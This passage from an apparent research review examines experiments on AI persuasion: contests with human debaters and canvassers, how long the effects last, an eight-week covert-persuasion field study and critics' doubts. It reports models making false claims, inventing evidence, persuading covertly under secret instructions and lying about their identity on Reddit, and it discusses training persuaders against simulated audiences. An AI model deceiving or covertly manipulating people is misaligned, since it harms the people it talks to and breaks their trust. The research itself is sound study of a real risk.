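Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and a 92-second delay, its effect fell by 4.2 pp, to the same level as that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). They changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

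The AI's lead therefore depended on the medium. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. A live call would remove most of the debaters' typing handicap and, if the AI spoke at a normal speed, most of its advantage in volume. The website also blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited, which kept out AI-written text but may have slowed them further. The AI meets this report's definition of "narrowly superhuman" for short typed conversations about policy with strangers, but nobody has run the same contest in speech.

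### More claims, and whether they need to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. The speed limit cut that to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for this number, the difference between AI and people was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

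The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, but they still made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 pp, then under the same logarithmic relationship, going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6 pp. The debaters apparently got more out of each claim, or persuaded people in some other way. So the AI seems to have had room to improve how it chose and presented arguments, which is what training against a simulated audience would be meant to teach.

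False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was inaccurate, as the share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models substantially raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against one. But a prompt that allowed only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories.

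These results are compatible if the topics differed in how many accurate claims were available. A persuader can find dozens of accurate claims on either side of a tax proposal, but probably not for a conspiracy theory. Rewarding a persuader for convincing a listener who can't check facts doesn't discourage it from inventing claims when the accurate ones run out, as the invented evidence in the courtroom simulations showed.

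### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, because an earlier study had found that conversations packed with general information were less effective at prompting action.

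Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely (11.3 to 18.1 pence).

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The bonus was also money participants had only just earned, and canvassers normally work in person. The experiment still shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers, at least when the action costs little and immediately follows the conversation.

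### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments repeated their ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

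The AI's lead persisted but was small. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If the two studies are comparable, much of the effect fades in the first few weeks and the rest fades more slowly. The effect on donations disappeared sooner, since neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months later.

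The small effect that remained is still informative because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

### From parity to a lead

In earlier contests, models and people had mostly been about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between models and people of 0.02 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.09).

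That average covers very different contests. The search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven estimates concerned a single written message instead of a conversation. One of the seven studies included in the average was an early result in AI's favor. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than people who had cash incentives to sway quiz-takers.

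Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out which features favoured the models. In their combined analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. There is good reason to distrust this analysis, because it fits five effects to 12 data points and ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4. Newer models, longer exchanges and a prompt that asks for information could each explain why AI went from matching people to outperforming them, and no experiment has separated their effects.

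### What simulated training would add

General training and a good prompt were enough to beat the experts. Researchers had found the prompts through earlier experiments on people, so human reactions guided the persuaders through the choice of prompt rather than through a reward. Simulated audiences may also have contributed indirectly, through the reward models that predict user approval in developers' ordinary chat training.

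The contests therefore include a win over experts, but no comparison of the same model before and after simulated training. The nearest evidence on what such training would add is the average gain of 0.63 percentage points that commercial models got from reward-model selection. A gain of that size would add little to a lead of 4.6 percentage points.

The speed-limited condition would be a good place to look for a larger effect. At full speed, a trained persuader might score higher just because it had learned to write more. If developers held a model to 51 words both before and after simulated training, any gain would have to come from better arguments or wording. The slowed AI had 1,396 conversations, enough to estimate its difference from the full-speed AI to within about 1.4 percentage points.

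The data from these contests could also help someone build such a persuader, because they include each person's opinion before and after the conversation. The researchers are keeping nearly all of the transcripts private, both to protect personal data and because the UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, is concerned that people could use transcripts labelled with outcomes to train persuasion models.

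### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss the persuader's topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant that worked much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

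- For eight weeks, the first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally.
- The second group had an unmodified assistant.
- The third group also had an unmodified assistant, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

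| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

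The obvious explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

The rarity of the assigned argument explains only part of the shortfall. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations. It was 0.034, which implies an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard the argument. Incomplete exposure therefore roughly halved the average effect, and the weaker effect on people who did hear the argument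 reduced it by another factor of five.

A sentence or two in passing is a much weaker message than a conversation, and some of its effect probably faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was twice as large, at 0.14, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

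The timing also favors the open conversation, because participants rated their views immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open effect faded as quickly as in the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

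Keeping the persuasion covert brought little benefit, since suspicion rose roughly in proportion to influence. Open persuasion had about 11 times the effect on attitudes and caused about 12 times as much suspicion. The comparison is loose because one group rated months of use and the other a single chat. The covert group used the assistant as much as the others during the experiment but was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

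The researchers also took 437 messages that had led to covert arguments, generated an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored both versions with a public reward model of user preferences. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. A developer who trains for both approval and persuasion would therefore face conflicting rewards when a user has asked about something else.

### The dispute over what the experiments mean

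Linch defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships, shaping what people pay attention to and deceiving them, and Linch's best guess is that current AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional. The contests suggest a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of those it targeted. Tadepalli calls persuasion experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't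 hold their views very strongly.

The reply rate is the most useful of these figures, though it needs a comparison with texts from human volunteers. The advertising evidence is weaker because a generated advertisement is a one-way message, which is little evidence about the conversations in which AI beat the experts. The lack of a late swing also doesn't rule out an effect of about a point, because election results have many causes. Tadepalli's other main example, OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, found that none of five operations had gained a real audience, but it dates from 2024 and describes people using much weaker models.

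Before launching the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 members of Prolific, the survey platform that supplied the participants in the expert contests. DeepSeek moved their views by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, compared with 0.36 among the voters in the field experiment. The two settings differed in other ways, but the results suggest that regular survey-takers may be easier to persuade than most people.

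Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the persuasive effects are real but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Cost estimates are consistent with this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the words costs almost nothing, so most of that money must go on getting people to read them. The same paper finds that traditional methods are much easier to scale up.

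One reply is that experiments understate what the models can do. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o involving the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran it on the forum itself, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The gap is suggestive, but the two tests measured different things. In the live test, the model also lied about who it was, claiming for example to be a trauma counsellor. Ethical experiments can't allow such lies, so they leave out a tactic that a malicious user could use.

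The published experiments may have under-elicited the models, which could be much more persuasive in each conversation than the results suggest. But the critics' best evidence is that few conversations happen, and even a much more persuasive model could have little influence over people who don't answer its messages.

This shortage may not last, which is a more direct challenge to the critics. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on future AI systems, argues that such systems could influence a person directly and through their allies, constituents and social media feeds, and that people might be unable to avoid these systems. For now, people rarely bring up politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned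 elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

### Which limits better training could move

A rough formula separates the persuader's skill from everything else:

$$\text{people moved} = N \times p_{\text{engage}} \times e \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the persuader can contact, $p_{\text{engage}}$ is the share of them who respond, $e$ is the share of responders whom a conversation persuades, and $s$ is the share of that effect that remains when it matters.

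Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would win over about 3,600 people. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, that would fall to about 1,400. Training that made the persuader 50% more effective would raise that to about 2,100. The extra 700 people would be 0.07% of the voters texted, which could decide a very close election but few others.

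Training against simulated audiences mainly affects $e$. A persuader can learn which arguments to choose and how to order and phrase them, and the contest at human speed suggests that general-purpose models can still improve at this. Because the factors multiply, a gain in $e$ is worth more where access is cheap. If exposure accounts for nearly all the cost of persuading a voter, a persuader 50% more effective would cut that cost from an estimated $48 to $74 to roughly $32 to $49.

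Training could also shift $p_{\text{engage}}$ a little. Fliggy's hotel-bargaining agent got more managers to respond to its opening line than the older system did. But that agent already had the managers' phone numbers and a business reason to call. Practice with simulated listeners doesn't give a persuader a contact list or put its message on someone's screen. Simulated listeners also always read the message, so a persuader trained on them gets no practice with people who would have ignored it.

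The decay of persuasive effects is difficult to train against because the reward arrives at the end of the conversation. A developer could reward changes that last, but would first need a simulator that predicts what people will think months later, after other conversations and news. The follow-up to the expert contests provides a few thousand records of such later opinions for training one, with a remaining effect of 1.9 pp. Repeated contact is the more obvious remedy, but it depends on people's willingness to come back.

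A persuader could also gain by choosing what to argue for. In nearly all the experiments with people, researchers assigned the conclusion and the persuader chose only how to defend it. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in both their interest and the persuader's, and then show them true evidence for it. An AI that searched for such actions better than people can might be superhuman without manipulating anyone. It might also get people's attention more easily, since they have a reason to listen to useful offers. Training it would require a simulator that accurately models what real people want and what the proposed action would do for them, which is harder than modeling their reaction to an argument.
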